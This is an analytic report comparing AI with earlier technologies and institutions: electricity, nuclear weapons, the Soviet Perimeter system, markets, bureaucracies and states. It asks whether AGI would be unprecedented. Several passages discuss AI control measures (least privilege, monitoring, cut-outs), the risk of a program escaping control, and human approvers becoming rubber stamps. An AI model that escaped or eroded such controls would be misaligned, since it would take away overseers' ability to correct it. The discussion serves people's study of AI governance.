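Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, used this history to explain why rapid progress in computing had brought disappointing gains in measured productivity. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, applied it to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. They intend this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation.

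Their argument about speed separates four processes that people tend to lump together. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the social process by which use spreads. Narayanan gives an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on them is a product. People who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Only later might society adapt, for instance by expecting software tailored to each person.

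Each stage has a different limit on how fast it can move. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself board games in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution is often justified. The health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

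Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that control depends on a system's power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, rather than its intelligence. On their account, people could lose control in two steps, if growing capabilities brought a system more power and it then used that power against human interests. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent systems from acquiring that much power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and so try to make them share human aims.

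They propose audits, constant monitoring, automatic cut-outs, and a rule from computer security called "least privilege", under which a program can reach only what its task requires. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, and they expect businesses to want this control because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had the most careful reputation, pulled ahead while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. But one industry with strong regulators and very visible accidents is weak evidence about others, and an error that harms only outsiders may cost a company nothing. They would answer that safety regulation exists to deal with such errors.

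Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may meet one of the five tests, making many decisions, but they deny that it must run without people or become hard to override. This is a serious answer to the argument that AGI would have no precedent, and it is also where their comparison with electricity is weakest. Engineers have always had to protect people from electric shocks, but they have never had to restrict a dynamo's permissions, as they might an AI's, in case it used them for an unintended purpose.

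Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, largely agrees about the pace. He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics very gradually and in a staggered way. But he adds that if AI eventually replaced human labour in most domains, the closest comparisons would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

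Neither of those revolutions was the work of a new agent. But once farming had let populations grow beyond what hunting and gathering could feed, people could not easily go back. Garfinkel's condition is about how large a change AI would bring, and a change as large as farming could happen without a new agent in charge. Kishtainy doubts that even machines able to improve themselves would make people economically obsolete. He cites tests devised by the economist William Nordhaus, most of which the economy was far from meeting, and notes that AI would still have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers.

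### The figures for 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the debate about adoption still relied heavily on an American survey from August 2024. It found that 40 per cent of adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These ranges imply about a quarter more output per hour of AI use, so the total gain was small mainly because people used AI so little.

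The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20 per cent of adults had adopted within three years of its first mass-market release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that buying a computer cost far more than using a chatbot, and that the comparison leaves out the hours people spent using each.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, argues that making a product available is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. Use of thinking models rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically.

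They treat this as an example of good product design. Electrification was different, because each factory owner had to decide to switch to unit drive and usually had to put up a new building. With GPT-5, one company changed a setting and a very large number of people began using a different kind of system, many probably without noticing. Reorganising a hospital or law firm around AI is still slow, but suppliers can now take some of the steps in adoption for their customers.

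More recent economic figures have mostly fit the "normal" view. Kishtainy wrote in December 2025 that AI had so far contributed only modestly to productivity. He expected faster results than from earlier general-purpose technologies, since computers had raised productivity more quickly than steam did. In May, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in November by the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), contains a technology scholar's remarks to a meeting of historians. In an introduction written for the newsletter, the scholar called adoption patterns to date "totally normal, and boring even".

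These figures are evidence against predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but they are much weaker evidence about what comes next. ChatGPT was three and a half years old when Thompson wrote. Electricity would not have shown up in national output that soon after Edison's first power stations either, yet it went on to transform manufacturing. A technology on its way to replacing most human labour might produce similar figures at this stage.

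National averages can also hide fast change in a few occupations. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers at a conference in July that their community was the first that needed to adapt, and that AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly.

### What slow adoption leaves open

Some critics in 2026 accepted most of the history but objected to what people inferred from it. They argued that we can learn about institutions from how quickly they adopt something, but rather little about the thing they adopt. This seems right, since a cautious hospital might take as long to appoint a surgeon as to buy a scanner, and an outsider could not tell from the delay which of the two could make decisions.

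Thompson considers a similar worry about self-improvement. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets. If AI systems learned to build better AI systems, then by the time institutions had adapted to the technology, a different one might be in use. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can do, and do it better. That is close to Garfinkel's condition, but it is a question about work, separate from the question of whether people could still switch such a system off.

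Others dispute the historical argument itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, is more sympathetic but objects to the word "normal" because it implies that AI behaves as predictably as technologies we already understand. He cites a fault that affected most answers from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, for about a day in May 2025.

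Narayanan and Kapoor had answered part of this in their 2025 guide. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in laws, budgets, organisations and the physical world, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They reject sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and say only that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, which he said did not worry him much.

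That qualification matters because people who call AGI unprecedented usually mean the period after such a discontinuity, so the two sides may disagree less about the next few years than their slogans suggest. According to the description of *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, Narayanan holds that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies for us to have "a road map". Precedents from the 1920s are useful as long as AI depends on people's decisions as electricity did.

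*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also concedes that slow diffusion is an argument about jobs and was never meant to cover misuse, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. For misuse they rely on resilience, such as finding software flaws before attackers do and fixing them. They point out that defenders survived the early internet worms this way, although 15-year-olds briefly brought down major websites.

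The same reasoning applies to a system that acts against its owner's wishes. The Morris worm did not need anyone to redesign a workplace before it could spread, and neither would a more capable program. The forty-year delay in electrification is therefore reassuring about employers replacing their staff, but has little bearing on a program that escapes control. Against that danger, Narayanan and Kapoor rely entirely on the limits that people place around AI systems, and those limits have to hold even as the systems need less and less help. A day after the reply appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan joined three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to criticise Google's account of how a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They objected that Google had not released the code or the logs, but accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could work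 on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

People's control over AI can also weaken while they keep the formal power to decide. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a forum post, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to picture chief executives deferring to AI on most of the big decisions about running a company. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a person who must approve every action an AI takes easily becomes a rubber stamp. The factory owners who turned down electric motors in 1905 understood their own accounts, but executives who could no longer follow the reasons for an AI's recommendation would find it much harder to refuse.

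### Nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Writers on military AI and international rivalry more often compare AI to nuclear weapons. These are almost the opposite of a general-purpose technology, because they have a single use and a few governments own them all. They are also the clearest example of a powerful technology that makes no decisions, which is why Harari could use Hiroshima as his example of a choice that people made.

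*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also list many differences. AI is software, which inspectors cannot easily detect or count. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Nothing has yet produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that the bombing of Hiroshima produced about nuclear weapons.

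Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because many of these authors do not need the two cases to be alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, as in the Baruch Plan, a proposal presented to the United Nations after the war under which countries would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one of the studies, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Still others cite such plans to show that serious people once considered very radical proposals. In this report's terms, Hatz is mostly defending nuclear weapons as an analogy. To be a precedent, they would need to resemble AI in the features that affect control.

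One such feature is how hard the technology is to copy. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be tracked. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the core techniques are well known and rival countries can catch up within months. Several writers covered in Hatz's review would control advanced chips instead. But some of them acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in nuclear history corresponds to publishing a trained model for anyone to download.

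*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, makes the most ambitious use of the nuclear analogy in the review. It adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under the paper's version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals could sabotage the facilities of any country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI. Because each country would know this, none would try. The strategy also aims to make the United States more competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

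Deterrence works on someone who has something to lose and can understand a threat. In this scheme, governments deter one another by threatening to break each other's AI. This is a reasonable model of rivalry between countries, but it assumes that the governments still control their AI. Threatening a government that had already lost control would achieve little. The nuclear comparison is therefore useful for thinking about what people might do to one another over AI, but hardly useful for thinking about what an AI might do on its own.

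Nuclear weapons show how far a technology can narrow its owners' choices. After 1945 each superpower could have stopped building bombs, but its leaders believed it was too dangerous to stop while the other continued. The pressure came from the other government, not from the bombs. In at least one case, the need for the weapons eased when the pressure did. South Africa secretly built six and then dismantled them around 1990, which the weapons had no capacity to resist.

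### Perimeter

Governments have worked to ensure that people decide when to use nuclear weapons. The United States, for example, fitted many of its warheads with coded locks so that the crew in charge of a weapon cannot arm it without authorisation. The claim that technology leaves decisions to people is hardest to defend in the case of Perimeter, a Soviet system designed for use when everyone meant to make the decision might be dead.

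The Soviet Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leaders before they could order it, as planners feared. David Hoffman describes it in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), relying partly on Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it. In a crisis, the leadership could activate the system in advance. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

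According to Hoffman, the Soviets considered a version with no crew but decided against it. Other insiders have given different accounts of how automatic the system was, and it is hard to know how much freedom the officers would have had. Yet there is evidence that a person in such a position can make a difference. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve many more, and correctly reported a false alarm.

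Like a thermostat, the automatic part of Perimeter fails the decision test because it applies fixed conditions whatever the result. It would have done so even if an accident had caused the explosion and a damaged cable had cut off contact with Moscow. Only the officers in the bunker might have asked whether retaliation still served any purpose. A version without them would also have failed the test, because it would still have followed a fixed rule, even though that rule controlled missiles.

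But once activated, that version would have removed the final decision from people, even though the machine itself would have decided nothing. The first premise of the no-precedent argument therefore holds if it means that machines like these made no decisions. If it means that people always kept the final say, it holds here only because some Soviet officers and officials wanted a human crew, and they could have chosen otherwise.

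### Scores on the five tests

None of these technologies makes decisions or has aims. Steam engines and electric motors, like the thermostat, partly meet the criterion of running without people. A governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed without anyone's attention, and an electric motor runs until someone turns it off, but steam engines need stokers and power stations need staff. Once launched, a ballistic missile flies without further direction and nobody can recall it, but maintenance crews look after it for decades before that.

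The growth test is a little harder to apply to electricity, which encouraged its own spread because each new use made the next power station more worthwhile. But people built every station, so electricity grew through human activity. Kishtainy observes that AI may also be a new method of invention, which could let it contribute more directly to its own development than electricity did.

| Technology | Decides | Own aims | Runs without people | Grows or copies itself | Forces people to adjust |
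|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | No | No | In part | No | Yes, especially hand-loom weavers |
| Electricity | No | No | In part | No | Yes, over decades |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | Only after launch | No | Yes, except their owners |
| Perimeter | No, but its crew does | No | In part | No | Yes, once activated |

The entries in the last column differ in who could have helped the people affected. A government can dismantle its own warheads, and Soviet leaders could leave Perimeter switched off. The weavers were harder to help. No mill owner set out to ruin them, and one who refused to buy power looms would probably have gone out of business without saving any jobs.

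## Markets, bureaucracies and technical systems that no one directs

The mill owner who bought power looms because his rivals had them was responding to a market that nobody ran. Systems that no one directs also shape much of modern life. No one sets the world price of wheat, and no committee decided that whole suburbs should be unlivable without a car. These cases challenge the claim that AGI would be the first human creation to escape human control.

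### What "autonomous" has meant

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a sweeping account of technology that follows its own logic in *La Technique* (1954, translated in 1964 as *The Technological Society*). By "technique" he meant any rational method of getting the most efficient result, so the word covers propaganda and police records as well as machinery. He argued that once calculation has shown one method to be the most efficient, the minister or engineer who signs the order only registers the result and doesn't really choose it. He also argued that technique grows without a plan, because each new method creates problems that require further methods, as fast cars require traffic police.

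Ellul called technique autonomous because he thought no outside moral, political or religious standard governed it. He thought people did all the work but their wishes had no effect on where it led, and he did not claim that machines had wills. He still denied being a fatalist. In a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that a general war, enough people determined to assert their freedom, or the intervention of God could change the outcome.

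In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner used "autonomy" in its political sense of self-government. If technology makes its own rules, the people who live with it no longer govern themselves. He explained this by fairly ordinary processes. A technology often works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it, as they built roads and refineries for the car. People also adjust their ends to the means they already have, which Winner called "reverse adaptation". An organisation with costly equipment looks for work to keep it busy, lobbies for favourable rules and stirs up demand for what it can supply. A space agency that has reached the Moon, for instance, looks for new destinations for its rockets. Winner blamed much of this on neglect, and in his reading of *Frankenstein*, Victor's fault is that he runs away from the creature he has made.

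The historian Thomas Hughes wrote in 1987 that large technical systems acquire momentum but never become autonomous, however long they grow. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his main study, *Networks of Power* (1983), in which he argued that social pressures and technical possibilities together determine how a technology develops.

An early power station mostly sold electricity for lighting, so its owner needed enough generators to meet evening demand, and they stood idle for the rest of the day. Generators that supplied 1,000 kilowatts for four hours would produce 4,000 kilowatt-hours a day. If the owner also supplied factories with the same power for eight hours in the daytime, the same generators would produce 12,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and the equipment cost per kilowatt-hour would fall by two-thirds. Connecting a neighbouring town that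 used electricity at different times was worthwhile for the same reason. *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept, explains the growth of continent-wide grids in this way.

Each extension of an electricity network makes it harder to change. Its owners have borrowed against equipment that takes decades to pay off, engineers have trained on it, and households have bought appliances that work with nothing else. In the 1890s eastern Japan bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, while western Japan bought American ones that ran at 60, and the two regions still use different frequencies. When the 2011 earthquake knocked out power stations in the east, the west had electricity to spare but could send only a little of it east. Few people would choose this arrangement now, but every new appliance has made it more expensive to replace.

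Hughes first described momentum in 1969, in a study of the German chemical industry. Just before the First World War, BASF had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure. Its engineers later looked for other uses for their skills and plant, and began making methanol and then petrol from coal. Synthetic petrol could not compete once oil became cheap. By then BASF's successor, IG Farben, had invested so much in synthetic petrol that in 1933 it accepted a guaranteed price from the new Nazi government. The directors could have closed the plant, but after twenty years of earlier decisions they would have had to write off a very large investment.

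### Places where people chose otherwise

Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes technological determinism as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. One of his examples is Lynn White's history of the heavy plough. In the wet soils of northern Europe, this plough needed eight oxen, and few peasants owned that many. Peasants therefore pooled their animals and land, a village council took charge of planting, and the medieval manor developed around these arrangements.

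Technological determinism, the claim that technology shapes society, does not imply that technology is autonomous, or outside human control. The heavy plough, for example, may have remade village life, but peasants still controlled the plough.

Historians have argued against both ideas by comparing places. If a technology developed by its own logic, it should turn out much the same everywhere. Louis Hunter's study of American steamboats, which Hughes admired, showed that boats on the Mississippi differed in technical detail from those on the eastern coast. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, Hughes adds that Europeans drove small cars partly because their governments taxed engine size. His best example is Britain, where people valued local government so highly that for many years they rejected power networks that crossed council boundaries.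 Just before the First World War, London had about 65 separate electricity suppliers, using ten different frequencies.

*Electrification, Refrigerators, and the Social Construction of Technology* quotes the historian David Nye, who denied that electrification was "an implacable force" and argued that each society shaped it differently. According to the same post, electric refrigerators once competed with gas ones, which had no motor to hum, and won partly because much larger companies promoted them.

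The British case is strong evidence against Ellul, since efficiency did not determine the councils' decision. It is weaker evidence that people can refuse a technology for good, because Parliament created a national grid in 1926 and Ellul could reply that efficiency was merely delayed. The steamboats are weaker evidence still, because the difference was mainly due to the rivers. These cases best fit Hughes's own theory that people have a lot of room to choose when a system is young and less as it ages.

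Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans, when specialists think society shapes technology. Their view is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a particular future for AI inevitable. But the specialists based it on machines such as steamboats and power lines, which could not respond when a town council rejected them.

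### Large models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans argue that large models are chiefly a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They group these models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. Cultural technologies, such as print, carry information from one person to another, while social technologies, such as markets, organise relations among many people.

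On Farrell and Shalizi's (2026) account in *AI as Social Technology*, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters helped to train the model, and with the workers who rated its answers. They therefore call it a "category error" to think that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. In the *Science* article, an agent is something that acts on a changing world, revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and designs new goals. Cultural and social technologies only transmit and organise what agents have produced.

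The four authors suggest that so many people make this error because we find it hard to think about very large systems without turning them into characters. We talk about what "the market" wants, and the authors call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* makes a similar point in Marxist terms, arguing that people mistake the product of human labour for something with a life of its own.

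Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make the opposite charge, calling it a "categorical error" to treat AI only as a familiar kind of technology. Each side can explain why the other would be mistaken, but these explanations are not evidence about what AI systems do.

"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" (*Science*) suggests that large models might do for written culture what markets do for the economy, and that seeing them as a social technology makes their potential effects look larger.

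### Prices and census categories

Farrell and Shalizi use the term "coarse-graining", from complexity science, to describe what these technologies have in common. A coarse-graining is a description that keeps a few features of something complicated and discards the rest. Following Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations, they argue that people need such summaries to coordinate in large numbers because they can process only a little of the information in the world.

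Friedrich Hayek's classic example, from 1945, was the price of tin. Suppose a mine floods and its owner has less tin to sell. Buyers compete for what is left, and the price rises from, say, $10 to $12. A boom in canned food could have caused the same rise, so nobody can work out the cause from the price alone. Yet the higher price is enough to make a manufacturer on another continent, who has never heard of the mine, switch to aluminium. When enough manufacturers do this, demand for tin falls and the price changes again.

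A census category works similarly, except that officials choose it. They draw up a list of boxes, each person ticks one, and the government uses the totals to draw electoral districts or share out money. Until 2000 the American census allowed each person only one race. A woman with a black father and a Japanese mother had to leave out one parent's race, and statisticians could not have recovered it from the totals. Families like hers campaigned for years before the government let people tick more than one box.

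They could campaign because specific people had created the category. No one in particular sets a market price, so a person ruined by it has nobody to petition, except perhaps a government willing to interfere with it.

Summaries also benefit some people at the expense of others. Farrell and Shalizi cite nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not need to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators could buy poor grain cheaply, mix in just enough good grain to reach the next grade, and sell the lot at the higher price. Farmers suspected this technical-looking system was being used to rob them, but found it hard to explain how.

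The consequences can be far worse when people act on a false summary. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took grain based on the reported figures, and more than 30 million people starved. In a less deadly case, central banks watched a handful of economic variables before the 2008 financial crisis and paid little attention to housing.

Language models are coarse-grainings of enormous collections of text. Shalizi (2025) explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that a model estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. Most of the passages that users type were not in its training text, so it has to treat some different-looking passages as alike and ignore the differences between them. This works well for common cases and less well for rare ones. Farrell and Shalizi add that nobody can say exactly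 which differences a model ignores. People harmed by a model may therefore have even more trouble explaining their complaint than the farmers did.

### A Singularity that began with steam

*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010) argues that the Singularity, which Vinge placed in the future, has already happened. "We call it 'the industrial revolution'", Shalizi wrote, and it was over by the end of 1918. He finds the usual signs of a Singularity in that period: technology grew in ways that even geniuses failed to predict, life changed beyond recognition, and vast inhuman systems of calculation and control appeared, which he identifies as markets and modern bureaucracies.

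*Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) drops the end date and calls the process an ongoing "Slow Singularity". It also quotes a 2023 *Economist* article by Farrell and Shalizi, which compares markets and bureaucracies to shoggoths, the shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their masters. Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 paper likewise dates the start of the Singularity to the Industrial Revolution and treats AI as its latest stage.

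The comparison is useful because it shows what people did about the earlier upheaval. The *Science* article points out that societies eventually introduced libel laws and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. People had to create all of these and revise them repeatedly. However, Shalizi's list matches Vinge's only if the Singularity means bewildering change. Vinge also expected the change to come from machines that were nobody's tools, whereas steam-age institutions needed people to draw up their plans.

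### Whether a market acts

Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand, but he said that "drive" was only the best word he could find, and that "agenda" or "purpose" would make them sound too human. A reader can therefore accept his whole description and still object that a market coordinates people without doing anything itself.

There is a reasonable case for saying that a market makes decisions. Prices respond to floods, fashions, wars and rumours, whereas a thermostat responds only to temperature. Simon called markets, business organisations and bureaucracies "vast distributed computers". The objection that only individual traders decide does not rule this out, because people make decisions even though their individual neurons do not.

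A market responds to the results of its own prices only when those results affect further bids. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen examined the 1973 famine in the Ethiopian province of Wollo. Food prices rose little, and some food left the province, because farmers who had lost their crops had no money to buy any. A merchant could have noticed that people were dying and given grain away, but the market could respond to their need only if they could pay. It therefore fails the decision test, despite all that calculation.

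A market also does not try to defend itself. When a government caps the price of bread, some bakers may sell it under the counter, and inspectors can find and fine them. But there is no larger opponent behind the bakers, anticipating the inspectors' next move. Comparing markets to Lovecraft's shoggoths is misleading here, because the shoggoths meant to rebel.

Bureaucracies are a little different because they consist of people whose job is to make decisions. Farrell and Shalizi, following Simon, emphasise that officials at every level have to choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale, and often redefine those aims as they go. An American relief agency of the 1930s, for example, had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against spending that would revive the economy. The officials make these decisions, though the law often treats the state or firm they work for as a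 single actor. Bureaucracy itself, like double-entry bookkeeping, is a method of organising work and has no purpose of its own.

### Systems that carry out long tasks

The *Science* article described the large models of early 2025. It found no reason in principle why a machine could not one day gather evidence and revise its beliefs as people do, but judged all existing attempts to be very far from this. It held that language models were no more agents than library card catalogues were. Shalizi went further in his own commentary. He argued that telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, and he denied that such models have goals even in the way a thermostat does.

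That may be true of a model that produces one answer and stops. It is harder to say of a program that uses a model to write code, runs the code, reads the error message and tries something else until the code works. This system responds to the results of its actions, as a thermostat does, but to many more kinds of result. Underwood's *The marionette theater of AI* discusses "stateful" agents on social media, which, unlike a bare model, are not frozen. They make plans and keep notes on the people they meet, although they sometimes forget to write the notes.

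Since 2025 the four authors have answered separately and rather differently. In his workshop slides *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) still describes generative AI as mechanised tradition, a way to access the stored formulas of human culture, and rejects the popular image of geniuses in a data centre. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) continues to contrast AI with children's intelligence. Farrell and Shalizi limit their joint paper to language models, but predict that even something close to AGI would work with lossy summaries and so handle unusual cases badly.

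Their prediction could be right without settling whether such a system would be an agent. They say that people and macaques rely on coarse-grainings too. Macaques exchange signals of submission, so each animal knows roughly who would beat whom without remembering every fight, and a macaque that relies on this crude summary is still an agent. It also doesn't matter much that a model's knowledge came from other people's writing, since most of a lawyer's knowledge did too.

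Evans has moved furthest, towards taking AI agents seriously as participants in society. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) note that an agent facing a complex task can start copies of itself, give each a different part of the work and then combine the results. They also report that some "thinking" models produce something like a debate between several points of view, although no one trained them to do so, and that strengthening this debate makes the answers more accurate.

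Their conclusion still keeps much of the 2025 article. They think intelligence has always grown through social organisation, as when a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts for a system whose economic function he did not understand. They therefore expect billions of people and AI agents to work together, rather than one supreme machine, and they want digital versions of courts and markets to regulate the agents. They argue that a courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury stay the same whoever fills them.

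This is a substantial change from the *Science* article, in which AI resembles the market, because here agents are among the traders. Marketplace rules depend on someone being able to identify and punish participants, which may be difficult if a participant can copy itself. Evans and colleagues also say that humans "remain in the loop", but this describes the institutions they hope people will build and does not follow from their evidence about the agents.

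### Scores for systems without a director

The scores depend on where we draw each system's boundary. Electricity failed the growth test earlier because people built every power station. But if the network includes the power companies, as it did for Hughes, it grows by its own activity, because those companies look for new customers. Markets and bureaucracies also pass the test if we count the people in them as parts of the system. However, a system that includes people in this way cannot run without them.

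Automated trading is a partial exception. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while programs passed contracts back and forth faster than anyone could follow. A five-second pause in trading, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had built into its system, helped stop the fall.

| System | Decides | Own aims | Runs without people | Grows or copies itself | Forces people to adjust |
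|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power network, including its companies | No, but its managers do | No | No, though the equipment does in part | Yes, through its managers | Yes, more as it ages |
| Market | No | No | No, except briefly where programs trade | Yes, through its traders | Yes |
| Bureaucracy | No, but its officials do | No | No | Yes, through its officials | Yes |

Markets, bureaucracies and undirected technical systems are independent forces in the weak sense for most of the people who live under them, but a determined government can override any of them if it accepts the consequences. In February 1942 the US government halted the production of cars for civilians, however much buyers were willing to pay. Any objection to the order, or attempt to get round it, had to come from people such as carmakers and motorists, not from the market itself.

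## States and corporations as artificial agents

States and corporations are better candidates than markets for an independent force that people have already built, because they can make decisions and carry them out in their own names, which markets cannot. In 1942, for example, the government halted car production and the carmakers obeyed. According to the second premise of the no-precedent argument, however, states and corporations acted only through the people who staffed them.

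### Hobbes's artificial man

Thomas Hobbes compared the state to a machine in *Leviathan*, published in 1651, two years after the English executed their king. The book begins by suggesting that a watch could be said to have an artificial life because it moves itself by springs and wheels. Hobbes likened the heart to a spring and the nerves to strings, and argued that people had already built an imitation of a human being in the state. He called it "but an Artificiall Man; though of greater stature and strength than the Naturall", made by people for their own protection.

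Hobbes imagined everyone agreeing with everyone else to let one man or one assembly act for them all. From then on the ruler's acts counted as theirs, so a treaty the ruler signed bound even the subjects who would have refused to sign it. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, connects this with the Latin word *persona*, meaning a mask. When an actor in a mask speaks, the audience attributes the words to the character. Likewise, when officials speak and sign documents, other people treat those acts as the state's.

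The historian George Dyson read Hobbes's state as a kind of distributed brain. Runciman disagrees, because Hobbes never credited the state with any intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought crowds and parliaments were usually stupider than the people in them, and he wanted a mechanism that would work even if the ruler was a fool. On this reading, a state has more strength and reach than a person but no more intelligence.

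### The First Singularity

The Cambridge political theorist David Runciman compared states and corporations with AI at a symposium of AI researchers, in *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017). In his 2023 book, he argues that people have spent several centuries building artificial versions of themselves with superhuman powers, in the form of states and corporations. These outlive their members and can keep promises that no individual could. A government can, for instance, borrow money for thirty years and repay it long after the ministers who signed the bonds have died.

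Runciman thinks modern states and corporations are distinctive because people can replicate them. Much the same institutional blueprint has made both Denmark and South Korea rich, though the two countries have little in common. The blueprint works more or less regardless of the people and places involved, whereas earlier societies found it very hard to transplant a political system from one country to another. Runciman therefore does not count ancient Rome or the Catholic Church as machine-like in the modern sense, although Rome was powerful and the Church has lasted for two thousand years.

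Modern states date from the seventeenth century and modern corporations from the eighteenth and nineteenth. In the past two hundred years, economic growth took off after millennia of near-stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this the "First Singularity" and attributes it mainly to states and corporations, which can make decisions and be held responsible for them. He adds that they went on to build the computers that might bring about a second Singularity. Shalizi also placed a Singularity in this period, but he identified its inhuman systems as markets and bureaucracies.

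The name "First Singularity" overstates Runciman's argument. Science, coal and steam engines spread over the same two centuries, and he lists several rival explanations, including luck. He claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change, which few historians would dispute.

An institution can also be easy to replicate without copying itself. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, but states did not copy themselves as the Morris worm did. Independence movements fought for new states, and lawyers drafted their constitutions, often using another country's as a model. Corporations come closer to passing the growth test, because a company's board can set up a subsidiary by filing a form and paying a fee.

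### Can a company decide anything?

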